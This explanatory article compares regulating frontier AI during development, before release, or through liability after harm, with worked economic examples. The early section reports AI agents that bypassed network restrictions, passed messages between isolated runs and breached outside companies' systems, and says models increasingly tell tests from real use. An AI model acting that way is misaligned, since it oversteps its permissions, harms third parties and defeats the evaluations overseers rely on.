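# Regulating AI after deployment, controlling its development, or relying on responsible developers

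## Where in an AI system's life rules can apply

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws, duties and official checks that govern how companies build, release and use AI systems. A government can act while a company is building a system, when the company releases it, or once it is in use and has perhaps done harm. It can also leave the building stage to the companies' judgement. The choice matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A small number of companies train them, at very great expense, and a single model may be used to write software, answer medical questions and screen job applicants. The people who could intervene, and the information available to them, change several times between the first plan for such a model and its everyday use.

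### One model from plan to everyday use

Before training starts, there is no model to inspect, only thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of power. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts the AI industry into seven groups of actors, from chip makers to end users, and finds the hardware end unusually easy to police. Officials can measure computing power, suppliers can withhold it, and outsiders can spot the largest sites, some from satellite images. There are also few suppliers. Nvidia holds 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only source of the extreme ultraviolet machines that leading chip factories need. A government, a chip seller or a cloud provider could therefore block a training run or attach conditions to it. None of them can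 observe what the finished model will be able to do, so they have to judge by the amount of computation, which becomes a worse guide as better algorithms produce more capable models with less computing. This measure also doesn't distinguish between uses, since the same chips serve vaccine research and weapons research.

The next stage is pretraining, the first and most expensive part of training, in which the model acquires its general abilities from large amounts of data. The developer's engineers can examine the data, test partly trained versions and halt the run. Outsiders can see the hardware and its power use but little else. To learn what was in the training data or what early tests showed, a regulator would need either a law requiring the company to report it or an assessor on site.

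The developer then trains the model further, for instance to follow instructions or write code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in ability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Some of these techniques involve no further training and instead let the model use more computing power on each answer. An official who measured only the initial training would therefore underestimate what some models can do.

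A company may use a model internally well before any customer sees it. The law has gaps at this stage, called internal deployment, and events in 2026 showed that harm can begin there. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes incidents during OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations between May and July. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) bypassed network restrictions, passed messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI's engineers were best placed to spot the problem, but they noticed some unauthorised traffic in May and understood its significance only after an audit in July. Anthropic afterwards searched roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and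 found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

A company can release a model in two ways. It can run the model on its own servers and sell access, in which case it can still change or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the trained parameters, making the model open-weight, so that anyone can run or alter it and the developer cannot recall it. An outside examiner could test the finished model just before either kind of release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The same report finds that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

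Many more people could intervene once a system is in everyday use, including the businesses that build the model into products, the platforms that spread its output, and the users who decide what to ask of it. They also know things that nobody could have known earlier. In an example from Curl and Rozenshtein, whether a generated video is satire or disinformation depends on how people circulate and receive it. Regulators and courts can look at complaints, incident reports and patterns in actual decisions. But somebody has to monitor a vast number of separate uses, and the first victims have already been harmed by the time anyone intervenes.

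### Three regimes and a fourth option

Governments can choose from three regimes, which correspond to these stages. Development control places legal limits or duties on a company while it trains a model or uses it internally, before any release. Pre-release approval bars a company from releasing a finished model until a regulator or licensed body has cleared it. After-deployment regulation consists of the duties, investigations, recalls, fines and lawsuits that take effect once a system is in use. A government can also pass no law about development and rely on developers to judge their own training runs. This option is compatible with either of the two later regimes, so a country with strict rules on release may still leave decisions about training to developers.

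Pre-release approval takes effect before the public can use a model but after the company has built it, so it does not control development. If the examiner refuses approval, the company still has the model. Staff can go on using it, a thief can copy it, and the refusal cannot undo anything the model did during training and testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. An examiner may ask for records of those decisions but cannot change them.

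Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, liken checks between training and deployment to the certification of a car model before production. The comparison works well for a credit-scoring program but less well for a frontier model. An uncertified car sits in the factory, whereas an uncertified model may run for months inside the company with access to a network. Gillis and colleagues also note that repeated testing and small internal trials blur the line between development and deployment.

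Requiring approval before sale also has some influence on training. A company that expects a refusal has a reason to train its model differently, since it could otherwise spend heavily on one it cannot sell. This incentive is much weaker for a model the company means to keep for its own research.

As for the fourth option, a developer that has doubts about its own training run can stop it, but Rosenbacke and colleagues find that outsiders at most laboratories can only ask, warn or publish. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to that of an employee. This would let outsiders see more, but would not by itself give them the power to stop a training run.

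### When a rule applies and when someone checks it

A law can target one stage of a model's life while inspectors check compliance at another. Gillis and colleagues call the first "rule timing" and the second "scrutiny timing". Lawyers generally use *ex ante* for before a harm and *ex post* for after it, but Gillis and colleagues distinguish three stages: before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. Scrutiny can come at the stage the rule targets or later, but never earlier, because an inspector cannot check a model against its training data before the data exist.

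A rule about how a model is trained counts as development control, even though a breach may be discovered only after release. Suppose a law forbids a lender to train a credit model on applicants' race. A regulator could demand proof of compliance before it grants a licence to train, or ask for documents before deployment. It could also wait until the deployed model rejects far more applicants from one racial group, and then inspect the training records. The European Union's AI Act allows this last approach. Under Article 79, market surveillance authorities can evaluate a system already in use against the Act's obligations, including those that concern the time before development.

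Late scrutiny has a cost advantage, which Gillis and colleagues show with a small model. A lender chooses between a risky lending policy and a conservative one. The regulator values the risky policy at 5 in good times and −1 in bad times, and the conservative policy at 2 in both. The lender earns more from the risky policy either way (6 against 4 in good times, 2 against 1 in bad). The training data partly predict which times will come. With probability 3/4 they point to good times, which then arrive with probability 2/3. With probability 1/4 they point to bad times, which then arrive for certain. The regulator prefers risky lending when the data point to good times and conservative lending when they point to bad times. Checking the lender's choice against the training data costs the regulator *c*.

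| Regime | Regulator's expected value | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy penalty for every bad outcome | 2 | 2.5 |
| Inspection of every model before deployment | 2.75 − *c* | 3.75 |
| Same standard, inspection only after a risky policy ends badly | 2.75 − *c*/4 | 3.75 |

With no rule, the lender always takes the risk. A heavy penalty for bad outcomes makes it conservative even when the risk is worth taking, so the regulator gains nothing and the lender loses. Inspection works better because the regulator judges the lender's decision rather than how it turned out. The last row is best because the threat of inspection is enough to change the lender's choice, and the regulator has to inspect only one time in four.

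Much of this depends on the size of the possible loss and the penalty. In the example, the worst outcome is a loss of 1, and the penalty is large enough to deter the lender. Where a firm has too little to lose, Gillis and colleagues conclude, inspectors should check before deployment. Saving money on inspections would also matter little if the possible loss were irrecoverable. The inspector also has to understand the model. For complex systems, the regulator may have only a simplified description, which helps only if it preserves the features over which the regulator and the firm disagree. Such a description is harder to trust if a frontier model behaves differently when tested.

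### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

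Collingridge gave several reasons for the slowness. Competitors concentrate on improving the established design and stop exploring others. Experts with a stake in that design resist criticism of it. Large systems with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure are expensive to change once built; his cases included nuclear power and the American space shuttle. Frontier AI has at least the heavy capital costs. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by *The Information*, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to 517 billion dollars in the eleven months to August 2026.

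His remedy was to favour decisions that people can reverse quickly and cheaply, and to keep several technical options open, which is different from calling for early bans. By that standard, selling access to a model is a better first step than publishing its parameters, because the developer can still withdraw access.

Taken literally, the dilemma would make every technology uncontrollable. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson argues that experience refutes this literal version. He separates the conditions for knowledge from those for control and finds that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. When biologists began to combine DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, experts disagreed on whether a modified organism could spread catastrophically. Research paused under a moratorium while they assessed the risk, then resumed under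 tighter laboratory rules. Knowledge was very poor, but control was strong because the research depended on public funding and was done by a small, closely connected community. Parson acknowledges that the good outcome may have been luck.

He considers AI a hard case because the name covers a loose collection of capabilities, so a rule is likely to cover too much or too little. This objection is weaker against a rule for the largest training runs, which are few and definable. But the developers of frontier models are mostly private companies, so governments lack the leverage through funding that they had over the biologists.

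With AI, "early" can mean early in the history of the technology or early in the life of one model. Companies train each new model while the public is using the last one. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment, an example of the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. Yet what people learn from one model's release can inform the rules for training its successor. Genus and Stirling read Collingridge as allowing for this, because knowledge about a class of similar decisions can help people avoid big mistakes even when they lack knowledge of the particular technology. How much it helps with AI depends on how closely the next model resembles the last, which is least certain when abilities increase suddenly.

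### What would favour early or late action

Evidence that a harm would be irreversible, or too fast for remedies to arrive in time, strengthens the case for acting early. Curl and Rozenshtein give a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as an example of a harm that fast. Evidence that harm starts before release also strengthens the case, and the OpenAI incidents provide some, though they seem to have caused nothing irreparable. Proof that models routinely detect release tests would strengthen it too, because approval would then be a weak last defence. Early rules also need a measurable trigger. Lawmakers could set one with some confidence if the size of a training run, or a test on a half-finished model, reliably predicted dangerous ability.

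The case for waiting would be stronger if harms were slow and reversible, if they depended mainly on who uses a model and for what, or if victims could trace them to a company able to pay. A record of confident predictions that failed would also favour waiting, because early rules rest on prediction. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of work on global AI governance, observes that AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that fall within traditional jurisdictions. In those cases, a bank or medical regulator may already have the powers it needs once the system is in use.

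Early and late rules also differ in who bears the costs first. Early rules impose costs on developers, who typically pass them on to consumers. Under late rules, victims bear the losses first and then seek compensation through a process that Curl and Rozenshtein describe as potentially slow, expensive and uncertain, and people with small losses and no lawyer may never be compensated.

Whether anyone can verify compliance matters as much as timing. An official can easily check whether a company submitted a model for review, but it is far harder to check whether the company's internal safety practices match its public commitments, so enforcement there depends on whistleblowers, audits and investigations. Development control deals largely with internal practices, so evidence that inspectors could not see inside a laboratory would count against it even if the harm were irreversible.

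## How liability after harm changes what developers do

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. Tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully harmed them, creates this expectation without requiring official approval in advance. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability as America's default way of governing frontier AI. Developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, as Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung explain in *Lawfare* (2024).

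### How the prospect of damages produces care

Suppose a company spends *x* on precautions, an accident then happens with probability *p(x)*, and the accident does harm worth *h*. The expected cost to society is *x* + *p(x)h*, and the best level of precaution minimizes this sum.

In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell uses this standard to compare the two main legal rules. Under strict liability, the company pays for every accident it causes, however careful it was. Its costs then equal society's, so it chooses the best level of precaution out of self-interest. Under negligence, it pays only if a court finds that it took less than reasonable care. If courts set that standard at the best level, the company will meet it exactly, because spending less on precaution would make it liable for the accidents it causes and spending more would bring it no further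 benefit.

Negligence requires more of the courts, which must work out how much care was worth taking and how much the company took. It also gives companies too little reason to limit how often they do something risky, because a company that meets the standard of care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. An AI developer might take reasonable care over each release and still release too many models.

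Liability matters most when the victims are not the company's customers. Customers who can see that a product is risky will pay less for it, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer even without lawsuits. But a hospital that criminals use an AI model to attack may never have bought anything from the developer.

### Shavell's four determinants

All this assumes that companies know their risks, can pay and cannot avoid being sued. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell identified four factors that determine whether a society should rely on liability or on safety rules set beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay, how likely it is to avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

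Liability has an advantage over regulation where companies understand a risk better than officials do, because it lets the companies choose their precautions. A frontier developer knows more than a regulator about its own tests and safeguards. But Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that nobody yet understands some of the worst risks well. Liability can also discourage a developer from investigating risks, because test records that may help to show it took care also give plaintiffs evidence that it knew of a danger. That knowledge can lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation as punishment.

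A judgment-proof company cannot pay the full damages a court could award, so it has no financial reason to worry about liability beyond its assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the problem acute among the young companies that sell AI legal services. The largest developers have more to lose. An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams cites a report that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. That value is not cash, and it would collapse in a disaster serious enough to produce huge claims, but a company worth that much still has reason to fear a $100 billion judgment. For companies of this size, the problem arises when harm reaches trillions of dollars or involves mass deaths, while for smaller developers it arises at much lower levels of harm.

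A developer may avoid a lawsuit because victims cannot show what it did wrong. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) find in *Catastrophic Liability* that many laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures and testing, which makes liability hard to establish. Ramakrishnan adds that plaintiffs may struggle to find expert witnesses, because many independent specialists once worked at the laboratories, may still own shares in them, or need their permission to study the models.

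Proving causation is another obstacle to liability. Courts traditionally require a better than even chance that the defendant caused the harm, and Shavell shows that a company has no reason to take care if it is sure the probability that it caused the harm will stay below 50 per cent. If attackers used several developers' models, the probability for each developer might fall below that threshold. Suits are more promising when one user dealt with one product. *AI Product Liability* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that a court treated a chatbot app as a product and allowed a claim over the death of a 14-year-old to proceed.

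Liability saves administrative costs in the same way as late inspection. The saving is modest when there are so few frontier developers, and litigation over a large disaster would be very expensive.

Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident, but that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. By his tests, it is reasonable to rely mainly on liability when a chatbot harms an identifiable user, but preventing an epidemic or a cyberattack on a whole country's infrastructure requires rules set in advance.

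### An illustrative calculation

In a hypothetical example, a precaution costs $300 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion harm from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It prevents an expected loss of $1 billion, so society gains a net $700 million. The developer has assets of $20 billion and a 50 per cent chance of liability if the harm occurs. Since it can lose at most $20 billion, the precaution reduces its expected liability by 1 per cent × 50 per cent × $20 billion, or $100 million. This is less than the precaution costs, so the developer declines it.

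| Developer's assets | Chance of liability | What the precaution saves the developer | Does it spend $300 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 50% | $100 million | No |
| $20 billion | 100% | $200 million | No |
| $100 billion | 50% | $500 million | Yes |
| $100 billion | 100% | $1 billion | Yes |

For a developer with $20 billion in assets, raising the chance of liability from 50 per cent to certainty would double the expected saving from the safety measure, but the saving would still be less than the measure's cost. The developer would decline the measure whatever the chance of liability, because it cannot lose more than its assets. A developer with $100 billion would adopt the measure even with a 50 per cent chance of escaping liability. The chance of a successful suit matters more to this richer developer, which would decline the measure if that chance fell below 30 per cent.

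Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that a Democratic member of the House circulated a draft bill on 7 October to make it easier to sue AI developers. Such a law would raise the chance of liability, which could change what a solvent developer does but not what the $20 billion developer does.

Regulators can make the opposite mistake. Suppose an official sees how much the precaution achieves at this developer and orders every other developer to adopt it. At companies with less capable models, it cuts the chance of the harm by only 0.1 percentage points. Each of them spends $300 million to prevent an expected loss of $100 million, which wastes $200 million. Four such companies would waste $800 million, more than the $700 million gained at the first developer. Under liability, a company that knew its own risk and could pay for the harm would have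 correctly declined the precaution.

### Using liability and regulation together

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) includes both errors in one model. The regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is, while the companies know but may avoid being sued or be unable to pay. Either regulation or liability can work better, depending on the circumstances, but combining them is generally better than using either alone. A common minimum standard sets the level of care for companies that can do little damage, and the threat of liability leads more dangerous ones to exceed it. That threat stops growing once the harm exceeds a company's assets, so preventing the worst AI harms would depend mostly on the minimum standard.

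Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) argue in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that whether liability and safety regulation are substitutes or complements depends on how well companies can predict the courts. They leave out the chance that a company will go bankrupt or escape being sued, and assume that it cannot be sure what standard of care a court will apply. The company chooses its precaution *x* to minimise *C(x)* + *A(x)R(x)*, where *C* is the cost of precaution, *A* the expected cost of accidents and *R* the probability that a court will find its care inadequate.

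Taking more care reduces both a company's accidents and its chance of losing in court. If the company has only a vague idea of the legal standard of care, a little more care hardly changes its chance of losing. It also gives less weight to preventing accidents because it might not have to pay for them, so it takes too little care. If it knows the standard fairly precisely, it takes too much care, because a small safety margin greatly improves its chances in court.

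A legal minimum helps, and complements liability, when companies would otherwise take too little care. This can also happen if extra precaution is expensive or companies expect courts to be lenient. If companies already take too much care, a minimum makes matters worse. Kolstad and colleagues find that even where a minimum helps, it should usually be lower than the ideal level of care, because companies know that courts may demand more than the minimum and will therefore exceed it.

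Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as their example of great uncertainty. Frontier AI resembles it, since courts have only begun to hear the first large group of cases. But a lenient minimum standard would be a mistake for catastrophic AI risk, because the argument for it assumes that the company can pay for the harm. Kolstad and colleagues suggest that regulation might be used without liability where a successful suit is practically impossible, such as when a harm is so new that its effects are unclear but possibly catastrophic. Neither model allows for learning about the harm over time.

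A country that uses both regulation and liability must also decide whether a developer that followed the rules can still be sued. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, assume that courts and regulators both make mistakes and that companies capture only part of the benefit of their products. Under these assumptions, fear of mistaken judgments keeps some worthwhile products off the market. Full immunity for companies that a regulator has found safe makes sense if the product would be worth having even without the precautions. Otherwise, these companies should face reduced damages. The paper suggests that immunity might be efficient for vaccines but not for aircraft. In the calculation above, the model without the precaution has an expected harm of $2 billion, so immunity would require benefits greater than that. Nobody could verify this for a frontier model whose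 worst-case harm has no agreed dollar value.

### Proposed repairs for AI

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the main policy problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. His plan, as Harvard College (2026) summarised it for a talk in February, combines strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

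**Strict liability.** People who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger must pay for the damage even if they took precautions. In *Your AI Breaks It?* Weil argues for treating frontier AI in much the same way, so victims would no longer have to prove negligence. Weil also believes negligence law cannot cover harm from behaviour that nobody knows how to prevent, because a court could not name the precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find that releasing the model was itself careless. He also objects that strict liability makes developers pay for misuse while much of a model's benefit goes to others, so they may hold back models that would do more good than harm.

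Strict liability can produce less care than negligence when the harm exceeds what a developer can pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1 per cent risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has a financial incentive to choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has a reason to choose the safer one, because a jury might then find that it took reasonable care and is not liable.

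This depends heavily on the courts. If they always held the $20 billion developer liable when it skipped the precaution and never when it took it, the precaution would save it an expected $400 million (2 per cent of $20 billion), so it would spend the $300 million. If a careless developer had an even chance of escaping liability, the expected saving would fall to $200 million and the developer would skip the precaution. When damages could bankrupt a developer, negligence therefore works only if courts can reliably tell careful developers from careless ones, and secrecy about safety practices makes that difficult. No liability rule can be enforced after a disaster that leaves no functioning courts.

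**Compulsory insurance** directly addresses the problem that a developer can't pay more in damages than it owns. Suppose the developer with $20 billion in assets had to carry $100 billion of cover, at a premium equal to the expected payout. The precaution would then cut its premium by $500 million, even if the chance of being held liable were only 50%, so it would be worth taking. But this works only if the insurer can check whether the developer took the precaution. If it can't, insurance makes the developer less careful, because the insurer bears the loss.

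In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes liability rules modelled on those for American nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable, regardless of fault and up to a cap, for events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses, and would have to insure against that liability. Trout expects insurers to pool their funds, inspect developers and lobby for stricter rules, as he says nuclear insurers have done. But in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), he notes cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged clients to hide information. He now favours a single specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly, for catastrophic risks only. He would bar a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owns, because the risk would stay in the company. Trout works for an AI insurance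 company, though it did not fund the research.

An insurer still has some reason to prevent a harm that nobody can pay for, but its loss stops at the cap, which Trout sets at $200 billion as an example. If the harm would be $5 trillion, a precaution that cuts the risk by one percentage point is worth $50 billion to society but at most $2 billion to the insurer. Trout argues that a much higher cap would mainly reduce AI development rather than make it more careful. Less development might be the right result when the possible loss is $5 trillion. He leaves strictly uninsurable risks to government and doesn't present insurance as a substitute for regulation.

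In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller, near-miss cases, so that developers pay in advance for uninsurable catastrophes that no one could compensate afterwards. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $2 billion, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a related minor accident. A $20 billion award after the minor accident would make the developer face that $2 billion beforehand. If the minor accident had only a 5 per cent chance, the award would have to be $40 billion, which a developer worth $20 billion could not pay in full.

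Weil accepts that the damages he proposes can deter only those large incidents that are associated with more likely small ones. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also acknowledges that developers might eliminate the small accidents, which serve as warnings, without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore base the award on how strongly the two risks are correlated, but a court would have very little evidence for estimating this. An economic model by Chen and colleagues supports part of his case, because in it damages above the actual harm in ordinary accidents can discourage companies from giving AI products too much autonomy. For research aimed at reducing extreme risks, however, no liability rule in the model is fully efficient, and regulation can do better.

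Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm, or to employ independent evaluators. Ramakrishnan would also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe if they had not employed such evaluators. Their personal wealth would not cover the damage, but they would risk losing it as well as the company. Several senators from both parties have called for criminal as well as civil liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (2026). Courts can impose a prison sentence even on someone who could not pay damages.

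Ramakrishnan doubts that such measures would be enough. A developer that has already caused ruinous harm may take even greater risks while the case is pending, because it has little left to lose and one large success might save it. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for building on tort law, since dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged and detailed regulation might be premature. By 2026 he thought those capabilities were emerging, and he now wants independent parties to have legal power to check, before any harm occurs, how developers investigate and reduce risks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also regards liability as necessary but insufficient.

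## Whether to wait for evidence when harm may be irreversible

A government that doesn't know whether a technology is dangerous can allow it and watch what happens, or hold it back and study it. Holding it back forgoes the good it would have done in the meantime, while allowing it risks irreversible harm. Economists call the benefit of keeping a decision open until more is known "option value". Since 2023, several economists have used this idea to work out how fast a society should adopt AI. Their answers differ mostly because they make different assumptions about whether people can stop using a harmful technology and how much they can learn about it without using it.

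### A two-period example

The numbers here are illustrative. Using a technology yields a benefit of 10 per period for two periods. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is harmful, in which case using it also causes 60 in harm per period. One period of use reveals whether it is harmful. The expected value of that period is 10 − 6, or 4.

Suppose the government can withdraw the technology after one period. Deploying now is worth 4 in the first period and 9 in the second, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the technology is safe and stays in use. Waiting for a perfect test yields nothing in the first period and 9 in the second. Deploying now is better, with a total of 13 against 9, because it provides the same information as the test and an extra period of use.

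If the government cannot withdraw the technology, deploying is worth 4 in each period, or 8 in total, while waiting is still worth 9. Waiting gives up 4 now and gains 5 later by avoiding a harmful technology.

The test may also miss harmful cases. If it catches only half of them, there is a 5 per cent chance that the government still approves a harmful technology and loses a net 50. That lowers the value of waiting by 2.5, to 6.5.

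| Can the government withdraw the technology? | Harmful cases the test catches | Deploy now | Wait and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All | 13 | 9 |
| No | All | 8 | 9 |
| No | Half | 8 | 6.5 |

With these numbers, waiting is better only if the test catches more than 80 per cent of harmful cases, even when deployment is completely irreversible. But the result depends on the size of the harm. If the harmful technology does 80 in harm per period, waiting is better, by 5.5 to 4, with a test that catches half the cases. If the harm exceeds 100 per period, waiting for a perfect test is better even if the government can withdraw the technology, because withdrawal doesn't undo the harm from the first period.

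### Why gradual adoption can be best

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, but nobody knows at the start whether it will. If it does, the sectors that have switched suffer damage, and some cannot switch back. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable to remove language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

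Each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. If the chance that one is coming starts at 20 per cent, and it would take 20 years to arrive on average, the chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and 3 per cent after 40.

A sector should adopt the new technology once the yearly gain from using it exceeds *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*, where *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* the yearly rate at which it would arrive, *η* the chance that the sector could not switch back, and *L* the total loss over all later years from being stuck with the technology. The sectors with the least potential damage adopt first. Others follow as *μ* falls and the new technology's productivity advantage grows. If every sector could always switch back, *η* would be zero and each sector should adopt as soon as the new technology was more productive. The planner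 in this model is risk-neutral, so the caution comes entirely from irreversibility.

In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) illustrate the rule with a 20 per cent initial chance of disaster, a 50 per cent chance that a sector using the new technology cannot switch back, and yearly damage of one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Adoption should take about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

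A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because the damage it can do grows with its abilities. Suppose a sector stuck with the technology suffers a net loss that starts at 1 a year. At the working paper's discount rate of 4 per cent, all its future losses are worth about 71 today if they grow by 2.6 per cent a year, but 500 if they grow by 3.8 per cent. Faster growth also moves more of the technology's benefits into the distant future, so a few years' delay gives up a smaller share of them. In the early years, it may still be right to adopt a faster-improving technology sooner, because it overtakes the old one sooner.

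The case for adopting AI more slowly when it improves faster depends on damage growing in proportion to ability. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) covers the case where damage is a fixed amount, and there faster improvement calls for faster adoption. They think proportional damage fits most feared harms of AI better. That is plausible for cyberattacks, since a model that finds more software flaws can do more damage. It is less obvious for students who stop doing their own work, since a mediocre model can already cause that.

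The figures of 40 and 60 years deserve little weight because they rest on the assumption that the two technologies start out equally productive, so early delay loses no output. A new technology that began with a lead would spread sooner. A different assumption makes the calculation too optimistic. It treats whether a disaster will happen as settled from the start, so every year without one is reassuring. With frontier models, a year without a disaster may be weak evidence about the next model if that model has abilities its predecessor lacked.

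In the model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Pervasive disinformation could be disastrous for democracy yet profitable for a social media platform, so the platform would be among the first to use AI when it should be among the last. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but regulators would need very detailed knowledge of the damage in each. A cruder policy bans the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen and leaves the others free to use it. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a well-chosen ban of this kind is better than no regulation if firms in every sector bear less than the full damage and the sectors are otherwise alike.

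### When harm shows only in use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it works for many harms of AI. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he assumes instead that the chance of discovering a harm rises with the share of the economy that uses the technology. Under this assumption, a regulator learns nothing during a pause that stops all use.

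His reason is that some effects depend on how people respond. Researchers can measure what a drug does to one body and expect much the same in others, but they cannot easily measure in a laboratory what happens to education once every student has a chatbot. Students may lose motivation when teachers can no longer assess their work, or they may gain from personal tuition, and either effect could take years to appear. A new social media algorithm may likewise seem harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once everyone uses it.

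Gans finds that if people can stop using the technology, learning through use is a reason to adopt it faster. This can hold even when the expected harm in the first period exceeds the expected benefit. In the two-period example, with no test available, if nobody learns anything from use, it is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below about 17 per cent. If one period of use reveals whether the technology is harmful and the government can then withdraw it, that threshold rises to about 29 per cent.

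When harm may be irreversible, whether to wait for evidence depends on what the regulator already believes. A regulator who expects more benefit than harm would approve full use if there were nothing more to learn, but the prospect of learning is a reason to allow less. A regulator who expects more harm than benefit may have a reason to allow limited use instead of none, because good results could justify more use later.

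Gans was responding to a 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his paper by Economic Policy, the journal that published it, concludes that unless people are very worried about the harms, a pause makes sense only if they can learn about them during it.

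His argument is convincing for jobs, education and misinformation. It is much weaker for dangerous abilities, because a developer can check whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon without releasing it. Models are getting better at recognising such tests, so waiting achieves less. But a poor test is a reason to deploy only if the possible harm is moderate. Suppose the technology in the example, if harmful, does 300 units of harm per period. After a test that catches half the cases, a technology that passes still has a 5.3 per cent chance of being harmful, so its expected harm is about 16, against a benefit of 10. Deploying at once also has a negative expected value, even with the option to withdraw. The best choice is to keep the technology out of use until there is a better test.

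How far Gans's case for speed applies to AI also depends on whether people can stop using it. In an opinion article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he writes that AI's unintended consequences are likely to be hard to reverse, and he recommends small experiments rather than a pause. Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by not publishing a model's parameters.

### Whether a small trial reveals enough

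A limited release is a compromise between deploying and waiting. In the two-period example, suppose the government lets a tenth of potential users have the technology and cannot take it away later. If this trial is certain to reveal any harm, the policy is worth 8.9, nearly as much as a perfect test. But if a tenth of the users gives only a 10 per cent chance of discovering the harm, as in Gans's model, the policy is worth 4.85, less than the 8 from deploying to everyone at once. A small trial is therefore useful for harms that a few users would reveal, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, but much less useful for effects on elections or the job market.

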